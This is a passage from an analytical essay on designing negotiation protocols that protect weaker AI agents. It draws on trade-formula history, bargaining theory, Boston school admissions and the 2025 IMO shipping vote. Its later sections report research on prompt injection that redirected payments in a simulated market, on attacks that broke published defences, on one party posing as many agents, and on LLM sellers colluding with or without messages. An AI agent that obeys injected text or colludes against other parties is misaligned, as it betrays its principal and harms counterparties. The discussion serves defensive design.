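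Negotiating issues as one package can also hold up all of them. WTO members put all but two of the Doha negotiations into one package with a deadline of January 2005, and never completed it. At COP31 in Antalya, states kept more of their decisions separate. They failed to adopt the main political text, the "Antalya pact", according to both Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) and Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, blame the failure on the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. But states still adopted decisions on climate finance and the Adaptation Fund, which developing countries would have lost for at least a year if everything had depended on the pact.

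Some items that states left unfinished, including a reform of how they make decisions, move automatically to the next conference. A small state therefore does not have to win a place for them on the agenda again, but a state that wants no decision can keep waiting.

### Rules that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to compare rotating proposers, guaranteed votes, simultaneous first offers, message limits, pauses or neutral deadlines between agents of unequal capability. Liang and Xu varied which side made the first offer and found no significant difference in how many rounds the talks took. That result doesn't show whether moving first would help a weaker agent get a larger share.

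Such tests would be fairly easy to run. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a negotiation protocol with fixed turns and message types that works with A2A and MCP, two common standards for connecting agents to each other and to tools. Researchers could repeat Liang and Xu's pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini under each rule. In that pairing, the GPT-5-mini seller's share was 14 points lower than a GPT-5.2 seller's. A rule protects the weaker seller if it shrinks that gap without causing many more talks to fail.

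The effect of equal message limits is especially hard to predict. States may limit how long and how often each delegate speaks, which keeps large delegations from dominating a debate. A similar cap might stop a strong agent from wearing down a weak one with arguments. But a weak agent may need more messages to find the same deal, in which case the cap would hurt it.

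## Can fixed formulas and sealed bids make skill matter less?

A protocol could also remove the haggling. If a formula or a posted price sets the terms and the agents can only accept or refuse, a persuasive or patient agent gets the same price as a clumsy one. Trade negotiators have used formulas since the 1960s, and economists have worked out fairly exactly what such rules can and cannot do. The rules make skill matter less, but they also prevent some deals that would have helped both sides, and the parties then fight over the formula.

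### Tariff formulas

In the first five rounds of talks under GATT, countries bargained over tariffs one product at a time. Each asked its trading partners for cuts on the goods it exported and offered cuts on its own imports in return. Francois and Martin (2002), in *Formula Approaches for Market Access Negotiations*, point out that small, poor countries do badly at this because their markets give them little to offer. Under a formula, every participating country cuts its tariffs by a common rule, so an exporter can gain even on products where it lacked the staff and leverage to request cuts.

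British and Canadian officials wanted to cut tariffs by formula in the 1940s, but the US Congress refused to authorise across-the-board cuts. Countries first negotiated cuts by formula together in the Kennedy Round of 1963–67. Francois and Martin report that average industrial tariffs fell by 35% in that round, compared with an average of 2.5% in the previous four. The formula probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the mid-1950s, as Lamp notes, American law barred the US from cutting any duty by more than 15%, and in 1947 countries had managed average cuts of about 20% by bargaining over single products.

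The best-known formula is the one that Switzerland proposed in the Tokyo Round of 1973–79:

new tariff = *a* × *t* / (*a* + *t*).

Here *t* is the old tariff and *a* is a coefficient that the countries negotiate. With *a* = 10, a tariff of 40% falls to 8% and a tariff of 10% falls to 5%. High tariffs fall by a larger proportion than low ones, and no tariff can stay above *a*.

| Old tariff | New tariff if *a* = 8 | New tariff if *a* = 10 | New tariff if *a* = 25 |
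|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 20.0% |

A formula also makes favours easier to see. If a country halves every tariff except those on textiles, the exception stands out, while the same favour could go unnoticed among thousands of separate bargains. Lamp quotes two insiders who, in their account of the Uruguay Round, list this as a disadvantage and call the method "excessively transparent".

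### What countries fought over instead

Formulas moved the bargaining to an earlier stage. Before the Kennedy Round opened, governments argued for a year and a half, largely about the rule for cutting tariffs. In the Tokyo Round, the United States, the European Community and Japan each proposed a formula, and negotiators knew how each one would affect their own tariffs. The Swiss formula was a compromise between the American and European proposals. The United States and the Community still used different coefficients. The American coefficient of 14 would have cut a 40% tariff to 10.4%, and the Community's coefficient of 16 would have cut it to 11.4%.

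More countries had the same argument in the Doha Round. The South Centre (2005), an organisation of developing countries, compared a Swiss formula that the United States favoured with a rival from Argentina, Brazil and India, which tied each country's coefficient to its own average tariff. For a country whose tariffs average 30%, a common coefficient of 10 would cut a 30% tariff to 7.5%, while a coefficient equal to its average would cut it only to 15%. Both fixed formulas leave no room for haggling once adopted, but they distribute the burden very differently. Countries' preferences also vary by subject. The WTO notes that Switzerland opposed the Swiss formula in the farm talks, while Uruguay preferred it.

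Exemptions mattered at least as much as the formula's coefficient. In the Kennedy Round, governments began with fairly short lists of exempt products, but each could withdraw offers if it thought the others were giving too little, and the lists grew. In the Tokyo Round, according to Francois and Martin, many of the exempt products were farm goods, textiles and clothing, which developing countries most wanted to sell. The highest tariffs in industrial countries were later about 50 times the average, compared with about five times in sub-Saharan Africa. So the formulas brought large cuts, but rich countries kept many of the tariffs that hurt poorer exporters most.

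Small differences in wording can have a similar effect. In the Uruguay Round, rich countries agreed to cut farm tariffs by 36% on average and each tariff by at least 15%. A country with tariffs of 40% and 2% could comply by cutting the high one by 15%, to 34%, and the low one by 57%, to 0.86%. The two cuts average 36%, but the average tariff falls by only 17%. Francois and Martin therefore recommend setting a target for the average tariff instead of the average cut.

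They also suggest applying the formula to everything first. A country that wanted an exception would then have to negotiate for it and compensate its trading partners. An AI platform could treat its standard terms the same way. A strong agent that wanted different terms would have to offer compensation, and the other side could refuse. The weaker agent would still need to know what the change was worth, but it would keep the standard terms if it did nothing.

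The Doha drafts did exempt the smallest countries from some cuts. A US official told Lamp that the chair of the farm talks would ask whether anyone minded exempting the poorest countries or small, vulnerable economies from a particular cut. Nobody objected, because these countries traded so little. The larger countries then negotiated the main cuts mostly among themselves. Members never finished the round, so none of these exemptions took effect as part of a final agreement.

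### A price that neither agent can move

Suppose a platform fixes the price at 70 before the agents from the earlier sale arrive. Each agent accepts or refuses, and the sale takes place if both accept. The seller with a limit of 40 and the buyer with a limit of 100 gain 30 each, however well they bargain. This rule is strategy-proof, meaning no party can gain by misreporting what it wants. The seller's answer doesn't affect the price, so the seller should accept if 70 is above its limit and refuse otherwise.

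A rule that sets the price halfway between two sealed bids isn't strategy-proof, because a buyer can gain by understating its limit, just as it can with a drafter who aims for the halfway price. If the seller honestly reports 40, a buyer whose true limit is 100 can report 60 and lower the price from 70 to 50. Sealing the bids stops one agent from wearing the other down, but a more capable agent can still judge better how far to shade its bid. Restricting agents to numbers, as Liang and Xu did, doesn't remove that advantage.

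No design for a single sale avoids this. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) states that fixed prices are the only rules that are strategy-proof, pass the buyer's whole payment to the seller, and never leave a party worse off than without a sale. *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* (2023) traces the result to Hagerty and Rogerson (1987).

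However, a fixed price prevents some good deals. If the seller's limit is 75, it refuses the price of 70, although the goods are worth 100 to the buyer and a sale would create a surplus of 25. If each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best fixed price is 50, which achieves 75% of the gains possible with perfect information. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) notes that for any fraction of the possible gains, however small, there are markets in which no fixed price achieves it.

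Research on these rules often uses a measure that gives higher scores because it counts the value of the goods to whoever ends up with them. By that measure, some fixed price always achieves at least about 63% of the maximum, and no fixed price can guarantee more than about 74%. But when the seller with a limit of 75 keeps goods worth 100 to the buyer, the outcome scores 75% even though the two have missed the whole surplus of 25.

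### What no rule can promise

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even a better rule would lose some deals. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit. If the two limits are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no rule can guarantee a sale whenever the goods are worth more to the buyer than to the seller while also meeting three other conditions: neither side expects to lose by taking part, each does best to report honestly if the other does, and no outsider has to pay a subsidy.

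The theorem covers haggling too. For any negotiation between two agents, one could write a program that takes their true limits, works out what each would have done, and gives the same result. If no such program can achieve every beneficial sale, neither can haggling, however capable the agents are. A platform should therefore compare a fixed price with what haggling actually achieves. In the example with limits between 0 and 100, the best possible rule without a subsidy achieves about 84% of the gains, and sealed bids with a halfway price match that if both sides shade their bids exactly as theory prescribes. The fixed price achieves 75%. Making skill irrelevant would then mean giving up about nine percentage points of the possible gains, which seems reasonable for a weak agent that would otherwise be shading its bids against a strong one.

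A subsidy would avoid the theorem's limit, but at great expense. In the original sale, the platform could charge the buyer the seller's reported limit of 40 and pay the seller the buyer's reported limit of 100. Neither side could improve its own price by lying, because each price depends only on the other side's report. The platform would lose 60 on the sale, which equals the entire surplus. A posted price also works if everyone knows that a sale is worthwhile. If sellers never need more than 50 and the goods are always worth at least 60 to buyers, a price of 55 loses no deals. Standard goods with stable costs come closest to meeting this condition.

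### School places in Boston

The best evidence that skilled people do better under a rule they can manipulate comes from school admissions, where no money changes hands. From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 pupils by a rule that filled places with first choices before considering second choices. A child who missed a popular first choice could also miss the second, because children who had ranked that school first had already filled it. Families therefore had to think about which schools they could realistically get.

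Only some families knew this. A group of about 180 parents met regularly to share tactics, such as pairing a popular first choice with a safe second one. But nearly 20% of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of those pupils got no place at any school on their list.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models a city in which some families rank schools honestly and others rank them strategically. In effect, the honest families lose their priority to the strategic ones at every school except their own first choice. In one example, a child has the highest priority at her second-choice school but loses the place to a child who ranks it first.

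In 2005, Boston switched to a strategy-proof rule. Schools now fill their places provisionally, and a child turned down by one school can take a place at another from a child with lower priority there. Families lose nothing by aiming high, because a child who misses the first choice still has full priority at the second. The child in the example would get her place. City officials argued that the new rule would help families who did not strategise or did so badly.

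Pathak and Sönmez proved that strategic families do at least as well under the old rule, provided they coordinate on the outcome that suits them best. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change and asked the city to help parents make informed choices instead. That remedy resembles giving weak agents better instructions. But when one more family learns to strategise, the families who already do so may lose and cannot gain, so they have little reason to share what they know.

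The strategy-proof rule removes the need for skill, but it doesn't make every unskilled participant better off. Some honest families did better under the old rule because they ranked a school higher than other honest families did. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (*Playing on a Level Field*, 2020) studied large random markets in which many pupils share the same priority. They found that many honest pupils preferred the old rule and many preferred the strategy-proof one, and that the same was true of strategic pupils.

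### Rules written into the messages

Such rules work only if AI agents follow them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao wrote negotiation rules as message formats. An agent could send an offer, an acceptance or a refusal. Each offer had to include a turn number, the proposed share of each good and a deadline that neither side could change. An agent could not worsen its own terms two turns in a row without giving a reason.

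A program between the agents checked every message before delivering it. If a message broke a firm rule, the program returned it to the sender with an explanation. If a message was valid but looked like a mistake, such as an offer that was worse for the sender than its last one, the program delivered it with a warning and kept a record.

The agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent's values were the reverse. Giving each agent all of the good it preferred was worth 400 in total, while splitting both goods evenly was worth 300, or 75% of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and rules, each between two copies of the same model.

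| Model and rules | Reached a deal | Share of maximum value, when they did | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
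| Llama 4 Scout, format and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The rise to 100% was smaller than reported. When the researchers read the three failed conversations between the Llama 3.1 agents, they found that their software had missed a deal in two of them, so the true rate was about 97%. The message format helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but barely helped the smaller model, which on average did little better than an even split. Adding the checker made results more consistent for both models, but improved the average only for the smaller one.

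The study doesn't report how the two sides shared the value, and it never paired a strong model with a weak one. Formats and checks may make a weak agent more predictable, but these results don't show that its principal gets a larger share.

### What an automatic check can catch

The study's checker had the rules but not the principals' limits, so it would treat offers to sell at 35 and at 70 as equally valid. The seller's own software could store the limit of 40 and block the losing sale at 35 without revealing that limit to the other side.

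The warning about worse offers would flag every ordinary concession, because each one is worse for the sender than its previous offer. For example, it would flag a seller who moved from 90 to 80 even after the buyer had raised its bid by 10. A more useful check for a weak agent might flag a second concession when the other side had not moved, which would not require knowing anyone's limit price. But no check on the format can stop a strong agent from making a misleading argument in a message that follows all the rules.

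### One model bids honestly, the other doesn't

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best policy in such an auction because the winner's bid doesn't affect the price it pays. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. With each model, the agent that valued it at 90 won all 30 auctions. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

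The researchers conclude that strategy-proofness depends on the model as well as the rule. In other words, the rule protects an agent from its opponents' skill but not from its own mistakes. Suppose an item is worth 90 to an agent and the runner-up honestly bids 65. Bids of 75 and 100 both win at a price of 65, so the mistakes cost the agent nothing. If a rival had bid 80, the agent's bid of 75 would have lost the auction and missed a gain of 10. If a rival had bid 95, the agent's bid of 100 would have bought the item for 5 more than it was worth.

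Simpler formats may reduce such errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has language models bid in sealed-bid auctions of this kind and in clock auctions, where the price rises in steps and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. At each step, the bidder compares the current price with its limit, as it would with a posted price, which should be easier than working out why an honest sealed bid is best.

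In a third task in Albayaydh and Zhao's study, three agents had to divide five jobs at the lowest total cost and all agree on exactly the same division within six rounds. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, with a division that achieved only 52% of the possible value. The researchers ran out of their daily allowance of model calls before they could test the other conditions, and they later found that the agents would have received the same instructions in all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether message formats help three parties agree, and the task may just have been too hard for a small model. The researchers suggest letting a majority accept a division, among other changes, but that would allow two agents to push the most costly jobs onto the third.

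### Contracts with many clauses

A posted price works because it leaves only two outcomes, a sale or no sale. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if the parties might rank three or more outcomes in any order, and every outcome is possible, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one party choose. The theorem doesn't apply to auctions because everyone prefers to pay less, which rules out most rankings. In a contract that covers delivery, guarantees and liability, the parties' preferences may not follow any such pattern.

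A platform could set a price for each optional clause. In the earlier example of later delivery, which saved the seller 15 and cost the buyer 5, a fixed payment of 10 to the buyer would make the clause worthwhile for both. This works well when the value of one clause doesn't depend on the others. If the buyer needs a longer guarantee only when delivery is late, the agents have to judge the two clauses together, and an agent may gain by misreporting how much it values one to get the other.

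Formulas can also leave out what a party wants. Lamp recounts that a group of developing countries raised hunger and the livelihoods of poor farmers in the Doha farm talks, and that these concerns became bargaining over numbers. A supplier worried about surviving a cancelled order could have the same trouble on a platform where parties can negotiate only price and quantity.

### An agent that gets its principal wrong

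Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent does best by reporting what its principal wants, but it has to know what that is. One agent in Anthropic's market did not know, and it bought a duplicate snowboard.

A posted price makes many errors harmless. Suppose the price is 70 and the seller's limit is 40. If the seller's agent mistakes the limit for 55, it still accepts and the seller still gains 30. The same error would change the price in a sealed-bid sale where the price is set halfway between the two bids. At a posted price, an error matters only if it puts the limit on the wrong side of 70. If the agent mistakes a limit of 40 for 75, it refuses and the seller misses a gain of 30. If it mistakes a limit of 75 for 40, it accepts and the seller loses 5.

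### Who chooses the number

A price of 45 is as strategy-proof as a price of 70, but it gives the seller 5 and the buyer 55. The seller would have done better with a weak agent that haggled and settled for 50. If the buyer picks the price, a posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Efficiency is also a poor guide to fairness. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* cites a result that the better of two procedures, an offer by the seller or an offer by the buyer, achieves at least half of the gains that any rule with honest reporting can. In the original sale, those offers would be 99 and 41, and each would leave the other side a gain of only 1.

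A platform could base the price on other people's deals, which neither agent in the current sale can influence. However, if weak agents have been selling similar goods for 50, using the average of past prices will make every new seller accept too little as well. The platform could instead base the price on sellers' costs. *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* reports that a price equal to one comparable seller's limit achieves at least half of the best outcome, counting the value of unsold goods. But if that seller's limit were 45, the buyer would again get almost all the gain from the sale.

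Negotiating over one number still has advantages for weaker parties. A trade association can study a single price formula more easily than it can supervise thousands of negotiations, and its members all have a stake in the result. States also had a reason for restraint that many firms lack, because a country that pushed for a very low tariff coefficient usually had to lower its own tariffs too. A retailer that always buys from its suppliers never has to sell at the price it proposes, so it has reason to push that price down. In a market like Anthropic's, where the same people buy and sell, participants would have more reason to agree on a price near the middle.

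## How can a stronger party get round a protective procedure?

A price formula or a voting rule governs only the negotiation itself. A stronger party can still threaten the voters, pay them, add voters of its own or take its business elsewhere. A rule therefore protects weaker parties only to the extent that these moves are difficult or expensive. Recent events at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, show how easy some of them can be.

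### The vote to postpone

In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework. Ships that missed their emissions targets would pay $100 or $380 per excess tonne, depending on how far they missed. The money would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. Adoption, planned for October, required two thirds of the votes cast.

On the last day of the October session, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The campaign group behind Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* recounts that the IMO's lawyers put the Saudi motion first because it was procedural. It passed, so states never voted on the rules themselves. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* gives the figures for both votes:

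| | April 2025: approve the draft | October 2025: postpone adoption |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 63 | 57 |
| Against | 16 | 49 |
| Abstained | 24 | 21 |
| Total | 103 | 127 |

The motion passed in October by 57 votes to 49, three more than the majority it needed. *Trump sinks global shipping climate tax* (Schonhardt, Mathiesen and Sapio, 2025) gives the margin as four votes. It was eight, although the vote would have been tied if four states had changed sides.

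Some states that voted for delay still supported the rules. But only 49 opposed the delay, 14 fewer than had approved the draft, even though 24 more states took part. Adoption would have needed 71 votes if the same 106 states had voted on it. The Saudi motion needed far fewer votes, and it let wavering governments avoid openly rejecting the rules.

### Threats and small states

In *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report that nine diplomats involved in the talks described an American campaign of threats. An Asian country's ambassador was told that its sailors would lose the right to go ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats were told that the United States might bar them from entering. The nine diplomats said the harshest language went to small or poor countries that depend on the American economy.

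The US government denied making personal threats or intimidating diplomats, but it threatened countries publicly. In August 2025, four Cabinet members said they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the IMO adopted the rules, according to E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax*. A week before the expected vote, another statement listed visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that Saudi Arabia and some other oil states also offered "sweeteners" to countries that voted against the plan.

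The Bahamas and Antigua and Barbuda had approved the draft in April but abstained in October. According to Energy Digital's *Sustainable Alternative Fuels*, a delegate from the island states told the BBC that these countries rely particularly on American trade and had come under heavy pressure. But Tuvalu, which had abstained in April because it wanted stronger rules, pressed for adoption in October. The Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Immigration says its delegation also came ready to adopt the rules.

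Small states had their own reasons to hesitate. Dominica's ambassador feared that higher shipping costs would raise prices in Caribbean countries that import much of what they consume. The prime minister of St Vincent and the Grenadines makes the same objection in St. Lucia Times' *Saint Lucia, SIDS left waiting as global shipping emissions deal sinks*. Researchers at University College London (UCL) had estimated that the rules could raise the transport costs of world trade by about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035.

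Much larger countries also changed position. China and India went from approving the draft to supporting the delay, while Greece and Cyprus abstained. *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, the UCL team's account in India Shipping News, calls American and Saudi pressure central but finds the whole shift hard to explain, so nobody can say how many votes the threats changed. The motion to delay would still have passed, by 57 to 51, if the two Caribbean countries that abstained had opposed it.

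Opponents also tried to stop silence from counting as acceptance. The IMO normally uses tacit acceptance, under which new rules take effect unless a third of the treaty's parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the alternative text required two thirds of the parties, with half the tonnage, to notify their acceptance. Governments would then have had to act for the rules to take effect, and opponents could have pressed them one at a time for years. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from a shipowners' association, notes that the meeting never voted on this change.

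### What happened in 2026

Support recovered in the spring. World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* gives UCL's count: 59 states accepted the framework as the basis for further work, while 24 supported a weaker proposal from Argentina and others. UCL's figures on who changed position account for only 51 of the 59, so they are a poor guide to which countries moved. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework again survived largely intact in September.

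The IMO had reserved 4 December for the adjourned session, but on 30 November it gave that day to its regular committee, so no adoption vote could take place. The committee then approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline drops the two levels of targets for now and lets shipping companies invest in green projects instead of paying into the fund. The investment option builds on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A delegate warned that companies would choose profitable projects, leaving small islands to benefit last.

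The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since ships and ports need many governments' cooperation. But seeking unity also gave the opponents concessions they might not have won in a vote. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

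The islands originally wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, so they had already compromised once. The EU can wait more easily because it has its own rules for ships' emissions.

### The price of a vote

A state that can veto a decision doesn't need to buy votes to block it. Majority rule removes that veto but gives an outsider a reason to win over the voters who are cheapest to buy. Researchers have measured how much money comes with a vote on the UN Security Council.

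Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received during their terms with what they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8%. A typical developing country got about $16 million more from the United States, and about $45 million more in years when the council faced important decisions. Aid rose when a country joined the council and fell when it left, so a lasting change in its relations with the United States is unlikely to explain the increase.

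Later studies found that lenders in which the United States has great influence similarly favoured temporary members of the UN Security Council. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that these members got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans, and that the International Monetary Fund attached about 30% fewer conditions to its loans to them. These studies show how members benefit from a seat, but not whether the money changed any votes. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) concluded in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* that American aid brought recipients' votes in the General Assembly closer to those of the United States.

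A country's people may gain nothing from such payments. *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) found that the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5% over four years relative to those of similar countries without a seat. The damage was greater in non-democracies, perhaps because aid helped their rulers stay in power.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that, in theory, an outsider can buy a whole committee for almost nothing by offering more for a vote that decides the outcome. Suppose three members decide by majority on a proposal that would cost each of them 10. The outsider offers 11 for a decisive yes vote and 1 for any other yes vote. Whatever the other two do, each member is 1 better off voting yes. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays 3 in total for a decision that costs the members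 30. Threats can cost the outsider even less, because nobody has to carry them out if everyone obeys.

### Secret ballots

Such offers work only if the outsider can see how each member voted. The vote to postpone the shipping rules was a roll call, which records every state's choice. A secret ballot would have made it harder to punish or reward particular governments.

The best evidence that secrecy protects dependent voters comes from national elections. In Chile before 1958, landowners could check how their workers voted. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that right-wing parties did much better where landowners had many dependent workers, and that this advantage disappeared once the ballot became secret.

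States also behave differently when nobody can see their votes. In 2001, the United States lost its seat on the UN Commission on Human Rights in a secret ballot. It had reportedly collected 43 written promises of support but got 29 votes.

Secrecy, however, also prevents citizens from finding out whether their government voted as it promised, and it can hide a bribe from everyone except the parties to it. At the International Whaling Commission in 2006, Japan proposed secret ballots, arguing that they would protect small states from pressure. Its opponents accused Japan of buying those states' votes with aid and wanted voting to stay public. The proposal narrowly failed.

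A secret ballot doesn't stop threats that depend on the result. If the United States had threatened to punish every IMO member if the rules were adopted, hiding the individual votes would have protected no one. Secrecy also fails when the vote is unanimous, because the result then reveals how everyone voted.

A principal may be able to see from its AI agent's log how the agent voted, so a large buyer could demand to see a supplier's log before placing the next order. Principals still need some way to check their own agents. The safest arrangement may be for an independent auditor to inspect the votes, with principals getting no record they could show to others. No experiment seems to have tested this arrangement with agents of unequal capability.

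### Taking the matter elsewhere

A strong party that dislikes a rule can move the negotiation to a forum where the rule does not apply, which scholars call forum shifting. The United States and the European Community did this when they left the old GATT at the end of the Uruguay Round. More commonly, the stronger party moves to bilateral talks, because the weaker state then negotiates without its caucus.

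A bilateral deal can undo what weaker parties have won as a group. In November 2001, developing countries won the WTO declaration on patents and public health. A month later, a trade agreement between the United States and Jordan took effect with stricter rules than the WTO's. For five years, generic manufacturers could not rely on the original company's test results to get a medicine approved. In *All Costs, No Benefits* (2007), Oxfam examined 103 medicines that had no patent in Jordan and found that 79% had no competing generic version. Oxfam had campaigned against such rules, and Jordan's small market may also have deterred some manufacturers. Jordan got better access to American buyers in return, so the agreement did not necessarily leave it worse off.

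Weaker parties shift forums too, but they need the new forum to produce a result, whereas a stronger party often gets what it wants just by leaving. After the December outcome at the IMO, Tuvalu's foreign minister said the islands were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice. In 2024, a group of small island states obtained an advisory opinion from the law of the sea tribunal that treats greenhouse gases as marine pollution. A court can strengthen the islands' legal case, but it can't set up a worldwide charge on ships' fuel.

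### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, a message from the other side contains text that an AI agent mistakes for its principal's instructions. Diplomacy has no close equivalent. A formal right to refuse gives little protection to an agent that the other side can instruct in this way. Bansal and colleagues tested such attacks in their simulated market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, successful attacks redirected all of the customers' payments to the dishonest businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt.

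Teaching models to ignore such text is an unreliable defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Limiting what outside text can make an agent do works better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates the principal's instructions from everything else the agent reads. In a standard test, it completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an unprotected agent completed 84%.

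In a sale, the protocol can restrict messages to numbers, as in Liang and Xu's trials, leaving no room for hidden text. But a contract with many clauses needs some prose.

### One principal with many agents

A firm can start any number of agents in minutes, whereas a state can't join a treaty conference twice. If five principals decide by majority and one of them registers four extra agents under false names, it controls five of the nine votes.

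A veto prevents this, because no number of false voters can override a real party's refusal. But it doesn't stop false identities from affecting how the gains are split. In the earlier game where five players divide a dollar and a random draw picks the proposer, each expects 20 cents. If one player secretly runs a second agent, it gets two of the six chances to propose. Under unanimity it then expects about 33 cents, and the others about 17 each. False members can also join a caucus and report its plans to the other side.

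Voting rules alone can't solve the problem. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) studies rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once. When there are two options and the rule treats both alike, the best such rule is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin.

The platform therefore has to verify identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for participants, a system can't reliably keep one party from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One owner can register several companies, so the platform has to check who controls each company, as well as which company each agent belongs to, and give each owner one vote. The theory behind this defence is strong, but there seem to be no measurements of how well it protects weaker AI agents in negotiations.

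### Collusion and side payments

Agents that should be competing can also work together against another party. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that AI sellers in a simulated market colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model and with pressure from a supervisor.

Message logs would help an auditor detect collusion, but agents can sometimes collude without exchanging messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer) describes experiments in which pairs of agents set prices after seeing only past prices and sales. Their prices still rose above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small changes in their instructions. A platform therefore has to examine prices as well as messages.

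Telling agents not to collude may achieve little without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared simulated markets that had no rules, a written prohibition, or software that monitored the agents, kept a permanent log and imposed penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% with enforcement, while the prohibition alone made no reliable difference. This is encouraging evidence for combining logs with penalties, at least where the software can monitor everything the agents do.

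It is less clear how often agents collude because they run on the same model. Copies of a model tend to reason alike, so they may reach the same plan without discussing it. If a large buyer's agent and one supplier's agent share a model, that supplier's rivals have some reason to worry, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of sharing a model. Requiring different models might reduce the risk, though different models can collude too.

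A buyer could make a side payment to the company that runs a supplier's agent, much as a donor can buy a government's vote with aid that doesn't help its people. A ban on such payments would address the conflict of interest, but violations would be hard to detect because a log of the negotiation won't show a payment made outside it.

### Refusing to use the protected platform

The simplest way for a stronger party to get round a protective rule is to trade where the rule doesn't apply. A supplier that depends on a large buyer will probably follow it to another platform. In the sale, such a seller would give up a fixed price of 70 for a haggled price of 50, because a gain of 10 is better than no deal. Verified identities, secret votes and careful message formats don't help a seller that has to leave the platform that provides them.

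A rule shared across platforms removes this option if the buyer would struggle to manage without any of them. The treaty that the Net-Zero Framework would amend works roughly this way. Dialogue Earth explains that a ship has to comply even when it docks in a country outside the treaty, because otherwise it would lose its safety certificate, and therefore its insurance and access to bank loans. Payment services or insurers could similarly refuse to handle deals made outside a protective protocol.

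No one seems to have tested such a rule among AI agents. The shipping treaty suggests that a rule like this can be hard to escape once it is in force, which may be why opponents worked so hard to stop the new rules before they were adopted.

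## What would a protective protocol for AI agents contain, and who could require it?

A protective rule would have to apply wherever agents trade, or a strong party could avoid it by trading elsewhere. The obvious place for such a rule is in the shared standards that agents already use to find and message each other. Those standards contain almost nothing about bargaining, but someone could build a protective procedure on top of them. In many cases, giving the weaker party a better agent would help it nearly as much and be much easier.

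### What today's standards cover

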